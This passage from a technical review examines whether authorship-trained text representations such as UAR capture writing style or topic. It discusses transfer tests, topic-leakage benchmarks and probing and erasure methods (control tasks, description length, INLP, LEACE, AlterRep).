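A representation that has learned about style should also be useful for stylistic tasks other than identifying authors. Transfer tests check this, but a result on a single task is hard to interpret. If UAR sorted texts well by style, its vectors might capture style in particular, or they might be good general-purpose vectors that would sort texts by topic just as well.

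Wang and colleagues therefore compared UAR with SBERT on two tasks, one testing style and the other topic. If authorship training has moved UAR's vectors away from meaning and towards style, UAR should beat SBERT at style and lose to it at topic. If one network is just better overall, it should win at both.

### Broad styles and news topics

The style task used CDS, a collection of texts labelled by style that Krishna and colleagues published in 2020. It contains Shakespeare, James Joyce, American English from several historical periods, social media messages, song lyrics, poetry, transcribed speech and the Bible. The topic task used Reuters-21578, a standard collection of financial news articles labelled by topic. UAR's authorship training had used only Reddit comments.

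The researchers drew two texts at random, took the dot product of their vectors and recorded whether the texts had the same label. They summarised the results as an equal error rate. If every pair with a dot product above some threshold counts as a match, raising the threshold accepts fewer non-matching pairs but rejects more matching ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of matching pairs rejected equals the share of non-matching pairs accepted. For example, if a threshold rejects 20 of 100 matching pairs and accepts 180 of 900 non-matching pairs, the equal error rate is 20%. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. Because the measure is based on shares, the large surplus of non-matching pairs doesn't distort it.

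Wang and colleagues also compared groups of texts, averaging the vectors within each group, because a single text may be too short to show its style. As they had predicted, SBERT consistently made fewer errors on the topics and UAR consistently made fewer on the styles.

They acknowledge that neither collection separates style from topic cleanly. Some CDS styles probably go with particular topics, and some Reuters journalists probably keep to particular topics. They therefore draw no conclusions from the error rates alone and rely on the comparison with SBERT. If anything, this overlap should have worked against their result, because topic differences in CDS would help SBERT and style differences in the Reuters articles would help UAR.

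However, this reasoning assumes that a representation that doesn't capture fine differences in topic doesn't capture coarse ones either. UAR could have lost the fine distinctions needed to tell two kinds of financial news apart but kept the coarse ones that separate the Bible from social media, in which case topic may have contributed to its success on CDS. The parallel Bible translations that Liu and colleagues used would make a cleaner style task, since every style would cover the same subjects.

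### Better at authors, worse at broad styles

Wang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the three UAR networks from their paraphrasing experiment, which were trained on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit authors. In a search through later Reddit comments, the MRR rose with the number of training authors, from 0.482 to 0.592 to 0.682. But on the CDS styles, the network trained on the fewest authors did best and the one trained on the most did worst.

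The researchers explain that recognising a broad style differs from recognising a person. To group tweets together, a network has to place different people's tweets close together, whereas authorship training pushes them apart. A network trained on more authors has had more chances to learn features that distinguish one tweeter from another.

This is plausible, but it weakens the style task as a test of the intended property. If a network can do worse at broad styles because it has become better at individual ones, then UAR outperforming SBERT on the same task is only indirect evidence that UAR captures how individuals write. Wang's survey makes the same distinction for formality. A representation that recognises formal writing well may still be poor at identifying authors, and vice versa.

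A representation learned from a style task can also transfer to authorship. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* trained a network on paraphrases, without author labels. The network came close to UAR's AUROC of 0.78 at judging whether two texts had the same author, and it slightly beat MSR, a multilingual network trained on 4.5 million authors.

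### Swapping topics between authors

A network might also need to recognise a familiar author on an unfamiliar subject. Researchers usually test this with cross-topic evaluation, in which the test texts come from topics absent from the training texts. Accuracy tends to drop sharply, but Altakrori and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell the cause from the drop alone. The classifier may have relied on topic, or its features may have captured too little of each author's style to begin with.

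They designed the topic confusion task to separate these causes by swapping topics between two groups of writers. They collected 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers from four sections of the newspaper (Politics, Society, UK and World). For each run, they divided 12 of the writers into two groups of six. In training, the first group's articles might all be about politics and the second group's all about society. In testing, the first group's articles would then be about society and the second group's about politics. They used the other two sections to tune the classifier. They repeated this with 100 random configurations.

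Suppose a test article is about society and its author belongs to the first group. A classifier that relies on topic will associate society with the second group and pick an author from that group, which Altakrori and colleagues call a cross-group error. A classifier that ignores topic but can't reliably tell similar writers apart may pick the wrong author from the first group, a same-group error. They take cross-group errors as a sign of reliance on topic and same-group errors as a sign that the features capture style poorly.

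Some cross-group errors will happen by chance, though. Every writer has five colleagues in the same group and six in the other, so about 55% of errors would cross groups even if they had nothing to do with topic. Only a higher share suggests that the classifier is relying on topic.

Sequences of parts of speech, combined with 371 conventional measures of style, were the features least affected by the swap. Adding them to other features, such as sequences of words or characters, significantly reduced topic confusion and raised accuracy. The language models BERT and RoBERTa did poorly, worse than simple counts of word sequences. But these were general-purpose models adapted to a dozen writers with a few articles each, so the result doesn't show how well a network like UAR, trained on a million authors, would perform.

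Wang's survey reports that Bischoff and colleagues tried a similar swap on fan fiction. They tested each author on stories set in a fictional world that the training data had never paired with that author. A classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% accuracy to 44.6%. In a milder version, they included a few stories with the swapped pairing in the training data and masked the less frequent words. Another type of classifier lost less than four points in that version. A few examples of an author on a second subject, together with masking, apparently removed most of the problem.

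Experiments like these need a collection of texts in which all the authors have written about the same topics, and such collections are rare. The topics also need to differ substantially. The *Guardian*'s Politics and UK sections presumably have a lot in common, so swapping them would change little.

### Topics that overlap

The same problem affects ordinary cross-topic evaluation. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, give the example of a dataset with restaurants among the training topics and cooking among the test topics. The labels differ, but the texts share much of their vocabulary, so a model that learned to rely on restaurant words in training can still rely on them at test time. They call this topic leakage. It can make a model that depends on topic look robust, and it can make the ranking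 of models depend on which topics end up in the test set.

They studied it in fan fiction from the 2020 and 2021 editions of PAN, a series of competitions in authorship analysis. The collection treats each of its roughly 4,000 fandoms (the books, films and shows that the stories build on) as a separate topic. In earlier work, Sawatphol and colleagues had found that the training and test fandoms shared names and keywords, and models did about as well on supposedly new fandoms as on familiar ones.

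Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a smaller set of topics that are unlike one another:

1. Turn every text into a vector with SBERT, and average the vectors within each topic.
2. Start with the topic that has the lowest average similarity to all the others.
3. For each remaining topic $i$, measure its similarity to every topic chosen so far. Call this set of similarities $S_i$ and compute a leakage score, $l_i = \text{mean}(S_i) \times \max(S_i)$.
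4. Add the topic with the lowest score, and repeat from step 3 until there are enough topics. Discard the rest.

HITS multiplies each candidate's average similarity by its maximum similarity to penalize near-duplicates. Suppose three topics are already in the set. One candidate has similarities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 to them, and another has 0.4 to each. Both average 0.4, but the first scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the second scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so HITS picks the second.

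Sawatphol and colleagues compared HITS selections with random selections of the same number of fandoms, 70 in the main experiments. They split each selection into ten parts that shared no fandoms, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. To detect leakage, they built a model that should fail on new topics. It reverses text distortion by masking the most frequent words and keeping the rest, so "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" keeps only "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden".

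According to Wang's survey, this topic model scored 0.874 on PAN's combined measure with random fandoms and 0.852 with HITS, a statistically significant drop. A model based on character sequences hardly changed, scoring 0.927 and 0.926. HITS also made the ranking of models more stable across random seeds and test splits.

But a fall of 0.022 is small for a model that is supposed to fail, and its AUROC was still 0.95 on the HITS selection. Some of this may be style carried by the content words. Another likely reason is that a verification model compares two texts, so if both mention swords and dragons, it can classify them as a match even when neither fandom appeared in training. The survey cites a finding by PAN's organisers that same-author pairs in these competitions are more alike in topic than different-author pairs. HITS makes the training topics less like the test topics, but it isn't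 designed to equalise topic similarity between those two kinds of pair. More stable rankings don't rule out a topic shortcut either, because a shortcut that works in every split would also put the same models on top each time.

### Varying the topic control

STEB, the benchmark for style representations, includes verification tests that control topic to different degrees. They come from PAN's 2022 to 2026 competitions on detecting a change of author within a document. A model can get some of the answers from topic on the easy and medium tests, but not on the hard ones. The table gives the AUROC that Rivera Soto and colleagues report for each level, and the MRR on separate datasets where the task is to retrieve texts by the same author.

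| Representation | Easy | Medium | Hard | Author retrieval (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD, a version of UAR | 0.866 | 0.759 | 0.612 | 0.776 |
| STAR, trained on authors from several kinds of source | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| MSR | 0.889 | 0.734 | 0.560 | 0.635 |
| StyleDistance | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.622 | 0.496 |
| CISR (Wegmann and colleagues' network) | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.459 |

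CISR, which was trained on authors from the same conversation, scores well below LUAR-CRUD on the easy tests but above it on the hard ones. From the easy tests to the hard ones, LUAR-CRUD's margin over chance (0.5) shrinks by about 69%, and CISR's by about 47%. MSR has the highest score in the table on the easy tests and the lowest on the hard ones.

The whole drop can't be attributed to topic. According to Wang's survey, the hard documents in the 2025 competition stick to one topic and also have authors with similar styles. Similar styles would lower the score of even a perfect style representation and may explain part of CISR's drop. The change in the models' ranking is better evidence than the size of any one drop, because all the models are tested on the same texts.

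Author retrieval gives almost the opposite ranking, with LUAR-CRUD at 0.776 and CISR at 0.459. Rivera Soto and colleagues say that topic and authorship may be correlated in the retrieval datasets. Subject matter clearly helps, since all-mpnet-base-v2, a model of meaning, scores 0.490 on them, slightly better than CISR. But it can't account for all of LUAR-CRUD's lead, or all-mpnet-base-v2 would have scored much closer to 0.776. UAR is also built to combine many texts by one author and usually trains on far more authors than CISR did.

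Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that none of their 40 models is best overall. Models that keep some content lead when topic helps identify the author, and models trained to ignore content lead when researchers remove that cue. The overall ranking depends on what the benchmark counts as style. One version of the total score follows the tasks researchers have used most often. LUAR-CRUD, STAR and another version of UAR are nearly tied on it at just under 51 out of 100, and StyleDistance gets 49.3. A second version gives equal weight to linguistic features, the styles of groups and individuals, and independence from content. StyleDistance leads on this version with 56.1, and LUAR-CRUD gets 43.6, less than the 45.2 of a RoBERTa model with no authorship training.

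The separate results within that second score are similar to what Wang and colleagues found with their three UAR networks. Among the style representations, LUAR-CRUD scores highest for individual authors, at 77.0, but it scores only 41.5 for dialects, where StyleDistance scores 56.9.

Technical choices, such as how to handle long texts, can also change the ranking. On Dutch, Greek and Spanish verification, MSR came first when the researchers truncated long texts to a fixed length. When they instead split each text into chunks and averaged the chunks' vectors, StyleDistance and CISR did best.

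### Language, genre and length

A representation may need to carry over to more than new topics. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) assembled *AuthBench*, a set of 428,150 documents by 153,825 authors in ten languages, nine main genres and four length ranges. They tested 47 neural models and three simpler methods without further training. The best model at retrieval placed a text by the right author in its top five for 25.8% of queries. The best at verification had an equal error rate of 7.6%.

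These two figures are compatible. The test set has 21,808 candidates, so wrongly accepting 7.6% of them would produce about 1,650 false matches for an average query, easily enough to push the right author out of the top five.

Language may also account for much of the verification figure. Huang and colleagues calculate it over all query-candidate pairs, and given the mix of languages in the whole collection, only about 13% of random pairs would be in the same language. If authors mostly stick to one language, a model that recognised only the language would have an AUROC of about 0.93. The best verifier, a version of Llama 3.1, has 0.968, and the best retrieval model, the general-purpose multilingual-e5-large, has 0.920.

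Scores also vary widely between genres. The best model for each genre ranks the right author in its top five for 83.8% of research papers but only 8.8% of media reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that individuals write more consistently in some genres, or that some genres have steadier conventions. Topic is another likely reason, since researchers tend to keep publishing on the same problem. A method that counts only short sequences of characters scores 61.3% on research papers and 3.5% on media reviews.

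The researchers acknowledge that language, genre and length are confounded in the collection because its texts come from different sources. If most of the Korean texts were short posts and most of the Chinese texts were long stories, for example, a lower score for Korean might be due to genre or length rather than language. Differences between these categories therefore show where models do badly, but they don't reliably show why.

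In a much smaller study, reported in Wang's survey, Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues avoided this by having all 21 students write on the same six topics in the same six genres. Classifiers identified the writer of 94% of texts on a topic missing from the training data, but only 82% of texts in a missing genre. A representation that carries over to new topics therefore won't necessarily carry over to new genres.

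### "Substantially stylistic" or "only loosely"

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that authorship representations are "substantially stylistic in nature" and that style may explain a large part of their success at matching authors. The September 2026 version of the survey by a different Wang cites the same paper as finding that the representations capture style "only loosely". This misstates the paper's conclusion, but it is more defensible as a judgement on the evidence now available.

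The 2023 conclusion rests on three kinds of experiment. UAR still worked after training on masked text, did far worse on paraphrased queries, and did better than SBERT on style but worse on topic. The last two results depend on the comparison with SBERT, and they are good evidence that authorship training shifts a network towards style. They don't show how much of the network's success at matching authors comes from style, although the word "substantially" in the conclusion suggests that much of it does.

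The survey relies partly on work by Terreau and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the author representations of the time predicted stylistic features worse than simple baselines built on sentence vectors, and that these representations depended mostly on meaning. It also cites the low scores on STEL-or-Content and the contrast in STEB between LUAR-CRUD and CISR, each of which does well where the other does badly. More broadly, it claims that accuracy at identifying authors is only loosely linked to the amount of style in the vectors, so improving one needn't improve the other.

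This claim is compatible with the finding that UAR is more stylistic than SBERT. The 2023 paper also gives it some support, because the network that was best at finding authors was worst at broad styles. Wang and colleagues left open whether a representation that identifies authors better must capture more style.

STEB offers some evidence for both sides. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic features from each model's vectors, excluding features likely to reflect meaning. They sorted each feature's values into five equally common levels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right 53.8% of the time with LUAR-CRUD's vectors and 45.6% with all-mpnet-base-v2's. This fits the 2023 comparison and goes against the older result from Terreau and colleagues. But the classifiers were right 57.9% of the time with RoBERTa-large, which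 has had no authorship training, so a model that is better at finding authors doesn't necessarily have more of these features in its vectors.

The verification tests bear more directly on the word "substantially". LUAR-CRUD's AUROC of 0.612 on the hard tests shows that it can use something other than topic, but it loses most of the advantage over chance that it had on the easy tests. The tests use short passages, however, and UAR may capture more style in the longer samples it was built for. The survey proposes running one representation through three existing designs: the same authors writing in several genres, different authors in the same conversation, and parallel texts with the same content. Using both long and short samples would better show how much UAR can do with style alone.

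## If a classifier can read topic or style from the vector, what follows?

The classifiers that Rivera Soto and colleagues trained to predict linguistic features are probes. A linear probe for topic has a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each topic $k$. It computes $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for each topic from a text's vector $h$ and predicts the topic with the highest result. Training adjusts only the weights and constants, not the model that produced the vectors. To predict a number, such as average word length, the researcher fits a regression instead.

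Suppose a probe distinguishes posts about bees from posts about trains with 95% accuracy. A reader might conclude that topic is present in the vectors, that it is easy to extract, or that the model uses it. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A classifier's success at reading topic or style from the vector is, by itself, weak evidence of a confound. A text reveals its own topic, so a vector that preserves the whole text must also contain the topic. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from such a vector.

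Even if a classifier can easily read an attribute from the vector, the attribute may not affect an author search, which depends only on the dot products between vectors. Suppose one of UAR's 512 numbers is 0.01 for every post about bees and −0.01 for every post about trains. A linear probe can give that number a large weight and classify every post correctly. But the number adds only 0.0001 to the dot product of two posts on the same topic and subtracts 0.0001 if the topics differ, which will hardly ever change a ranking. The retrieval test of Liu and colleagues has the same limit.

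### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the representation and how much from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Hive" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

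| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

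The random labels should be assigned by whatever feature the probe might use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 study of language models' step-by-step reasoning, assigns them by position in the chain of reasoning, because position alone partly predicts the outcome there. For a topic probe on authorship vectors, the shortcut would be the author. If the beekeeper's posts are in both the training and the test data, the probe can predict the label "bees" from the author's identity instead of the topic. A researcher could check for this by giving each author a random topic label.

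*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is nothing like language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for it simply memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe ranked worst of those compared on selectivity but best on the study's other evidence. The researchers traced the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. It can, because the labels depend on the word, which can usually be identified from its vector.

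### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. They calculate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently take few bits.

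Suppose 1,000 posts are each about bees or trains. Without a probe, sending the labels takes 1,000 bits. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first 100 labels using 100 bits, and both sides then train the same probe on them. If that probe gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. With another representation, the probe might learn nothing useful until it had 500 labels, which would bring the total to 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but topic is easier to extract from the first representation.

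Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, followed by the result for the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, one fixed vector per word | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags but needed far more bits to learn them. Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second method of calculating description length, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

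The two measures can still disagree. Layer 1 does better on description length for parts of speech, but Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity at layer 2 (31.4, against 26.0 at layer 1). Neither measure rules out a confound. If nearly all the casual posts in a dataset are about bees, a probe for casualness could achieve a short description length and high selectivity by detecting that topic.

### Probes of author embeddings

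Terreau, Gourru and Velcin (2021), in *Writing Style Author Embedding Evaluation*, probed two author representations of the time, both built on Doc2Vec, an earlier method for turning documents into vectors. For comparison, they averaged each author's sentence vectors from SBERT and from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), neither trained on authorship. They then used a non-linear regression to predict 301 style features from these vectors. The features alone were enough to identify the right author among 50 novelists and other writers 88% of the time, so they capture individual differences.

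The table gives results for 664 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The researchers standardised the features, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Representation | Error: sentence and word structure | Error: punctuation | Error: parts of speech | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE, averaged | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 74% |
| SBERT, averaged | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 76% |
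| Author vectors from character sequences | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 73% |
| Author vectors from words | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 81% |

Terreau and colleagues conclude that author representations mostly reflect meaning. This fits the word-based representation, which is the best at predicting topic and the worst at predicting style. It fits the representation built from character sequences less well, because that one predicts topic slightly worse than the others and punctuation slightly better. The experiment shows more clearly that training on authors doesn't guarantee better access to style than a good model of meaning provides. The researchers acknowledge that some style features also vary with genre (frequent line breaks suggest poetry), so USE may partly predict these features from what the books are about.

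### Equal features, unequal performance

Kulumba and colleagues found models with nearly the same probe results but very different success at finding authors. All started from the language model ModernBERT and were trained on the same scholarly texts with the same loss, but they differ in how they compare two passages. One kind averages the token vectors in each passage and compares the averages. Another uses late interaction, which matches each token in one passage to the most similar token in the other and adds up the similarities. A third does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. Recall in the top 20 search results was 0.121 with averaging, 0.485 with late interaction and 0.497 with pairs.

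The researchers then trained linear probes for nine kinds of stylistic feature at each of 23 layers. The results hardly differed between models, so they could not show which models were four times better at finding authors. For average word length, the easiest feature to predict, the probes explained at most 57.5% to 58.0% of the variation, and 57.6% with E5, a general search model without authorship training.

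However, the probes read an average of the token vectors, even in late-interaction models, which compare tokens one by one. Averaging loses information, since a passage with token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average as one with (0.5, 0.5) twice. The late-interaction models may therefore contain more stylistic information than these probes can detect, and Kulumba and colleagues limit their claim to the features and probes they tested.

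To investigate use, they turned to activation patching, which swaps part of a model's internal state and measures the effect on its output. They had 148 sets of three passages: an anchor, a passage by the same authors, and one of similar length by a different author or team. For each set, they followed these steps:

1. Run the same-author passage through the network and save its token vectors at every layer.
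2. Run the other passage, but replace its vectors at one layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and score the result against the anchor.
4. Repeat this for each layer.

The test used only sets that the model had originally ranked correctly, and measured how often the model still ranked the same-author passage first. Chance would give 50%. The rate passed 75% at layer 10 with averaging, layer 16 with late interaction and layer 15 with pairs. The gap appeared whether the wrong passage came from unrelated authors or from a team that shared a member with the right one, and also when the two same-author passages came from different fields.

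Kulumba and colleagues had predicted this gap from how the models train. Averaging gives every token an equal, small share of the training signal, and the network has to arrange the information so that it survives the average. Late interaction sends the signal only to the best-matching tokens, so the network can keep refining individual tokens in later layers.

Patching also changed the score itself about ten times less with averaging than with late interaction, though this may partly reflect scale, since late interaction adds up similarities over about 130 tokens. The researchers then patched the networks at eight points during training. With averaging, the layer where recovery sets in moved down from the top of the network to layer 9. With late interaction, layers 5 to 10 mattered only briefly. The researchers suggest that the network first matched identical words and stopped doing so as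 the training examples got harder, but they did not test this.

The patching results are hard to reconcile with the procedure the paper describes. If step 2 replaces every token's vector, the later layers receive the same input as for the same-author passage. With late interaction, the score should then recover almost completely at any layer. The patched passage would also tie with the same-author one, but the measure counts only cases where the same-author passage scores higher. The exact layer numbers therefore need to be confirmed. The fourfold gap in recall and the matching probe results do not depend on them.

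Even a flawless version of this test would not show whether the models use style, because swapping a passage's whole internal state transfers its topic along with its style. The wrong passages come from the same academic field, but a research team's narrower subject could still identify it. To test for style alone, a researcher has to change only the style.

### Erasing an attribute

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove an attribute from a model's vectors and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the same year. For an attribute with two values, INLP trains a linear probe, scales its weights $w$ to length 1, and removes that direction from every vector:

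$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The probe can no longer read the attribute from the vectors, but another probe might find it in a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new probe and repeats the step until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing many directions could damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. The table shows how well BERT predicted words after the removals. Before them, it was right about 94% of the time.

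| Attribute | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. The last layer apparently contains the information without using it, though earlier layers may have used it. Across six attributes, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure. Six attributes are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result shows that an attribute can be easy to decode and still be unimportant.

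Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, a one-step alternative, in 2023. It changes the vectors as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the attribute. No linear classifier can then predict the attribute from the vectors better than one that ignores them.

A researcher could use either method to erase topic from UAR's vectors and then repeat the author search. But if most of the posts about bees are casual, casualness helps to predict topic. An eraser that leaves no linear way to predict topic must then also remove some of the style. If the MRR fell, the researcher could not tell whether losing topic or losing style had caused it.

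### When the probe relies on the confound

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated attribute even when doing so does not improve its accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is positive for bees and negative for trains, and the second is positive for casual writing and negative for formal writing.

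| Text | Vector | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Bees, casual | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bees, formal | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Trains, formal | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Trains, casual | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the first number identifies every topic, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also identifies every topic, but its margin is $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training selects it. The selected probe uses style because style and topic go together in the two texts closest to the boundary, even though they are uncorrelated across all four.

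INLP then removes the combined direction. A style classifier that checks only whether the second number is positive would have been right on all four texts before the erasure, but the erasure removes the information it needs for two of them. Under amnesic probing, this would count as evidence that the classifier had used topic, though it never did. A second round of INLP would reduce all four vectors to zero.

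Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained classifiers only on examples in which the attribute to be erased never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned it. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicts another. They then used INLP to erase information about the presence of negation words such as "never". This should have left the classifier unchanged, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data for INLP, its accuracy eventually fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stopping the erasure early did not reliably help. On an artificial task, a classifier depended more on the unwanted attribute partway through the erasure than at the start.

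Removing random directions would not catch this error, because they are unlikely to contain much of the style that the topic probe removes. Another control from Elazar and colleagues might catch it. They give the model the correct labels for the erased attribute as extra input and retrain its output layer. This fully restored BERT's performance when the attribute was broad parts of speech. When it was grammatical relations between words, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so INLP had removed something else as well. Similarly, telling an authorship model which posts are about bees would not restore lost style.

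### Shifting an attribute instead of removing it

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply that the earlier criticism applies only to methods that remove an attribute. Other methods change its value, for instance from singular to plural. The researchers compared both kinds on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys".

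They checked each intervention with separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were uncorrelated. Completeness ($C$) measures how fully the intervention changed the number of "boy", and selectivity ($S$) measures how little it disturbed the number of "keys". Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low. The table gives each method's most reliable setting in the final layer.

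| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, shifts the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, shifts the value non-linearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP, removes the attribute | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, removes the attribute | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that it does better because its result corresponds to a real sentence, one about "boys", while INLP's would need a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which no English sentence has. The probes used to check the removal may therefore be inaccurate on INLP's vectors, which are unlike any they trained on, and this would make INLP's removal look less complete than it is. But tests on edited text also show incomplete removal. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, a probe with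 the confound erased still responded to it, though less than an ordinary probe did.

The non-linear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The paper's new method changed the intended attribute completely and was more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient-based methods in most of the grammatical tests.

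These studies weaken the case against interventions in general, but they don't solve the problem Kumar and colleagues identified. AlterRep still disturbed the grammatical number of the other noun, and if it starts from a probe that mixes topic with style, it will shift both. Topic and style are also harder to separate than the grammatical numbers of two nouns. To shift topic in an authorship representation, a researcher would first need a probe trained on texts in which topic and style vary independently, such as the essays by 21 students on the same six topics.

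## How can a probe's sensitivity to a named confound be measured?

Psychologists have faced this problem in tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test should agree with other measures of the same trait, and that it fails if it agrees too closely with tests of something else. They cite the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike compared with a test of mental alertness in 1936. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. One of them, on sense of humour, correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of the alertness test, so the scores gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

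Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not pick up a neighbouring attribute. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that two measurements should correlate only as far as the things they measure are related, so the correlation need not be zero. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so even a perfect measure of service would correlate with food quality. But among restaurants with equally good service, the service score should not depend on the food.

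Researchers who measure social concepts from text seldom check whether their measures capture the intended property rather than a confound. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, reviewed 17 influential papers of this kind and found none that fully demonstrated it. They suggest using regression to see how much of the variation in a score other attributes can explain. In their example, topic features explain 78% of the variation in a gratitude score. But these features are compressed word counts, which presumably register "thanks" and "thank you". They alone predict the gratitude labels almost perfectly, so much of the 78% may reflect gratitude itself rather than topic. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by changing the confound in a text while leaving the intended property alone.

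### Four measures

Ayal Klein does this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, using probes that turn a language model's internal vector into a score $s$. The intended property $T$ and the confound $N$ are each 0 or 1, and $\rho$ is the share of texts with $T = 1$ that also have $N = 1$ (and equally the share with $T = 0$ that have $N = 0$). At $\rho = 0.5$ the two are uncorrelated. At 0.9 they agree in nine texts out of ten. Klein compares four measures:

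- Decodability is the AUROC of $s$ for $T$, on test texts with the same $\rho$ as the training texts.
- Leakage is how well $s$ predicts the confound among texts with the same value of $T$, or $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t |\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T = t) - 0.5|$.
- The reversed-correlation score is the AUROC for $T$ on only those texts where $T$ and $N$ differ, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food, or the other way round.
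- The confound shift is the average change in $s$ when an edit changes only $N$, divided by the gap between the two classes of $T$:

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean of } s(\text{text with } N=1) - s(\text{same text with } N=0)}{\text{mean } s \text{ when } T=1 \;-\; \text{mean } s \text{ when } T=0}$$

The class averages in the denominator come from test texts in which $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. Otherwise the gap between the averages would include some of the confound's effect.

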